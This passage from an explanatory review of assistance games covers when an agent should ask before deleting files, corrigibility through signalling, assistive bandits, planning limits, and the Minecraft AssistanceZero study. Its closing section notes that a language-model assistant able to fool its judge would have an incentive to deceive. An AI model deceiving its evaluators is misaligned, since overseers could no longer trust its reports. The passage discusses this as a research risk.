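Another is delaying irreversible acts. The agent could spend the meeting clearing temporary files that nobody needs. If the delay then did no harm, waiting would be better than asking now at any positive c. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) isolates this part of the problem in games where the assistant learns the reward at some later time, learns nothing about it before then, and has to decide what to do in the meantime.

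The third benefit is that the agent can learn from ordinary behaviour, without asking the user a question. Suppose half of the users who need the results would open the folder during the meeting, compared with 5% of those who don't. If the agent sees the user open it, the probability that they need the results rises from 10% to 53%, and the expected value of deletion is then about −3.3.

Machines can also learn to ask questions without a built-in way to do so. In *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist* (2019), a simulated assistant learned to move into its partner's field of view, which worked as a question. The partner stepped closer only if the object in view was worth collecting. In another experiment, ten people scored higher with a trained assistant than alone, but the assistant did even better with the simulated partner it had trained with.

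### The assumed model of the person

A person can benefit from giving up a little immediate reward to teach the robot what they want. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. The person makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49. Two staples are worth 1.02, slightly more than the 1.00 for one of each. But a robot that expects the person to maximise immediate reward would interpret two staples as a clear preference for staples and make 90 more, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person gives up 0.02 on their own items and gains 4.1 on the robot's. A robot that takes this demonstration literally will infer that θ is exactly 0.5.

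Taking people literally can also leave them unable to correct a machine. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, consider a person and a robot who each add one block to a structure. Shape X needs both blocks at the side. Shape L needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. Someone building alone would always start at the side for X, but only half the time for L. If the robot gives X a prior probability of b and sees the person place a block at the side, its new probability for X is

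b / ( b + (1 − b)/2 ) = 2b / (1 + b).

When b is below 1/3, this is below one half, so the robot puts its block on top and completes L. A person who wants X cannot prevent this, because a block on top would be even stronger evidence for L.

The solution is for the robot to expect people to signal their goal. It then reads a block at the side as X and a block on top as L. Signalling doesn't lower the reward here, because a person who wants L can just as well start on top. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that, if the players are perfectly rational, one round of such reasoning gives an optimal pair of policies whenever each goal has its own signal that doesn't lower the reward.

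This robot relies on people signalling. Suppose 90% of people want L, and each correct block earns 1 while each wrong one loses 1. A person and the literal robot together earn 1.8 on average. With the robot that expects signals, they average 2 if everyone signals but only 1.1 if nobody does, because half of those who want L then start at the side. The robot that expects signals is better only if more than about 78% of people signal.

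A wrong prior can be just as damaging because, as with the choice of comparisons, an overconfident assistant assigns little value to asking. If the agent with the disk put the chance that the user needed the folder at 0.1% instead of the correct 10%, it would delete the folder without asking unless the penalty for asking were tiny, and one user in ten would lose results they needed.

### People who are still learning what they want

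Most assistance games assume that the person knows θ. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) drops this assumption. In each round, the person requests one of several options, the robot chooses one, and the person sees the reward from that choice. The robot sees the requests but not the rewards.

If the person knew what they wanted and made only occasional mistakes, the robot could choose the option they requested most often, and its total expected loss would stay finite however long the game lasted. This rule can fail when the person is still learning what they want. Suppose one option always gives a reward of 0.5, and another gives 1 with probability 0.9 and otherwise 0. A person who tries the second option once and gets 0 may never request it again, and a robot that follows their requests then loses an average of 0.4 per round forever. Chan and colleagues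 prove that a robot can avoid this by occasionally trying every option on the person's behalf, less and less often over time. The person sees the results, and the robot can eventually infer the best option from their requests.

People who learn well on their own are not always the easiest to help. Someone who repeats an option after a success and switches after a failure keeps leaving good options, so without help their losses grow in proportion to time. But the robot can infer from their requests exactly what happened in each round, so it can choose as well as if it saw the rewards itself. In simulations with four options and 50 rounds, this person's total regret with a trained robot was 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the best learner without help.

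These gains require the right model of how people learn. The experiments used five simple algorithms in place of human learners. For one that usually picked the option with the best average so far, help based on the correct model raised the total reward by 2.13, while help that assumed the learner already knew its preferences lowered it by 3.95. Help based on that assumption was worse than no help for four of the five learners. In a later review, *Summarizing and reviewing my earliest ML research paper*, Chan still thinks it is important to model human learning, but is unsure how a practical algorithm should do it and regrets not testing with real human data.

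### Planning costs and the 63% barrier

Fern and colleagues prove that finding the assistant's best policy is PSPACE-complete even if every action has a predictable effect. This means it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, and no known method solves all such problems quickly. Their proof uses people whose actions reveal nothing about the goal until it is too late to help. Offering the most useful next step works well if people act competently and accept useful help, and if bad suggestions do no harm. When the goal determines the person's next action, each wrong guess rules out goals that hold at least half of the remaining probability. With 1,000 equally likely goals, the assistant therefore misses at most about ten chances to help.

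The calculation is harder when the person is also a player. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) exponentially reduces the computation needed for each planning step by using the fact that the person has full information. The method also allows for people who are not perfectly rational.

In Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, the person and the assistant must learn to work together over T rounds. Each round has its own goal. The person sees it and acts, and the assistant sees only that action before responding. Both then observe the reward. Assistance regret compares their total with that of the best fixed pair of policies, chosen with hindsight:

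α · (best total for a fixed pair) − (total obtained).

With α = 1 this is ordinary regret. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give efficient algorithms for α = 1 − 1/e ≈ 0.63, with regret that grows no faster than T^(3/4), ignoring logarithms. The average reward therefore approaches at least 63% of the best possible. If the players agree on a code beforehand, the regret bound improves to √T.

To see where the 63% comes from, suppose a person can press one of k buttons and the assistant must assign a ready-made answer to each. An answer earns 1 if it suits the person's goal and 0 otherwise, so the assistant should choose k answers that together suit as many goals as possible. It can choose them one at a time, always taking the answer that suits the most new goals. Each choice closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap to the best possible total. After k choices, the gap is at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ of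 that total, which is never more than 1/e, or about 37%, so the assistant achieves at least 63% of the best total. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share in every such problem unless P = NP. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show that the same limit applies to learning in assistance games unless RP = NP. Most computer scientists consider both equalities unlikely.

The barrier concerns worst cases and computing time, so an assistant may do much better in a particular game. The positive result is also limited, because it prescribes a learning algorithm for the person as well as the assistant, and real users will not follow one. It also requires goals that do not depend on earlier play. If an adversary can choose each goal in response to what happened before, then with three goals and two human actions the pair can lose at least 1/6 per round on average, however long they learn. People's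 wishes are not adversarial, but the guarantee does not cover an assistant that changes what its users want.

### AssistanceZero

Early experiments used small worlds with a few goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) scaled the approach up to building houses in a version of the game Minecraft. Only the person sees the plan of the house. The house occupies a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions with ten block types, so there are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. Each correct change to a block adds 1 to the reward, and each wrong one subtracts 1.

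PPO, the algorithm from early RLHF, mostly learned to do nothing, because an assistant that has not yet worked out the goal usually places blocks wrongly. Even with changes to its reward and training objective, it built only 7% of the house. AssistanceZero trains a network to predict the goal and the person's next action, then uses these predictions to search through possible futures. For each simulated step, it averages the reward over the predicted goals, as in the separation argument. But it also simulates what the person would do next and how that would change its predictions, so it can take future learning into account. In the same test, it built 27% of the house.

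To train it, Laidlaw and colleagues needed a simulated person. Models that only maximised reward built much faster than people and predicted their actions poorly. The best choice combined planning with imitation of five people over 18 recorded sessions. With this simulated person, the results were:

| Assistant | Person's building actions | Share of house built by assistant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | None |
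| Trained to predict people's actions | 240 | 2.3% |
| Then fine-tuned on an expert assistant | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26.0% |

Real participants rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the fine-tuned assistant and 4.0 for an expert human. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They were impressed that after a person removed one or two wrong blocks, it learned from the correction and removed others like them.

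The user study is good evidence that an assistant trained with a simulated person can help real people, but weaker evidence that assistance games are better than other ways to train assistants. The fine-tuned assistant learned from only nine sessions with an expert, while AssistanceZero could practise in a simulator that revealed the true reward of every action. Laidlaw and colleagues did not test RLHF, partly because it is hard to say whether a step to the left is better than a step up.

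### Language models

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024) used a language model inside a small assistance game to estimate how likely a person would be to give an instruction under each possible plan. This helps the assistant infer the person's goal, but the method does not train the language model itself as the assistant.

Laidlaw and colleagues outline how developers could train a language model assistant with an assistance game, but leave testing the idea to future work. Messages would be the actions, and a written description of a task would be the hidden goal. For programming, the goal could be a set of tests that the assistant cannot see. One language model would play the user, and another would judge at the end whether the assistant had completed the task. The researchers expect such training to encourage clarifying questions and discourage deception, since fooling the simulated user would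 not change the judge's verdict.

The plan still depends on a learned or approximate reward. If the assistant can fool the judge, it again has an incentive to deceive, and optimisation can amplify the judge's errors, as it can with any reward model. Hidden tests avoid some of these problems but cover only what someone thought to test. A simulated user who explains their wishes more clearly than real people do would train the assistant to ask too few questions. Even if training goes well, a network that behaves as though uncertain about the user's goal in simulated conversations may not do so in unfamiliar ones.

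Chan argues in *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later* that assistance games were never widely adopted because they were too hard to apply directly to large models, and that the theory was not very fruitful either. AssistanceZero weakens the first objection, since it handled a goal space far too large for explicit planning. But its simulator had an exact reward for every block, and most of what people ask of a language model has no such reward.
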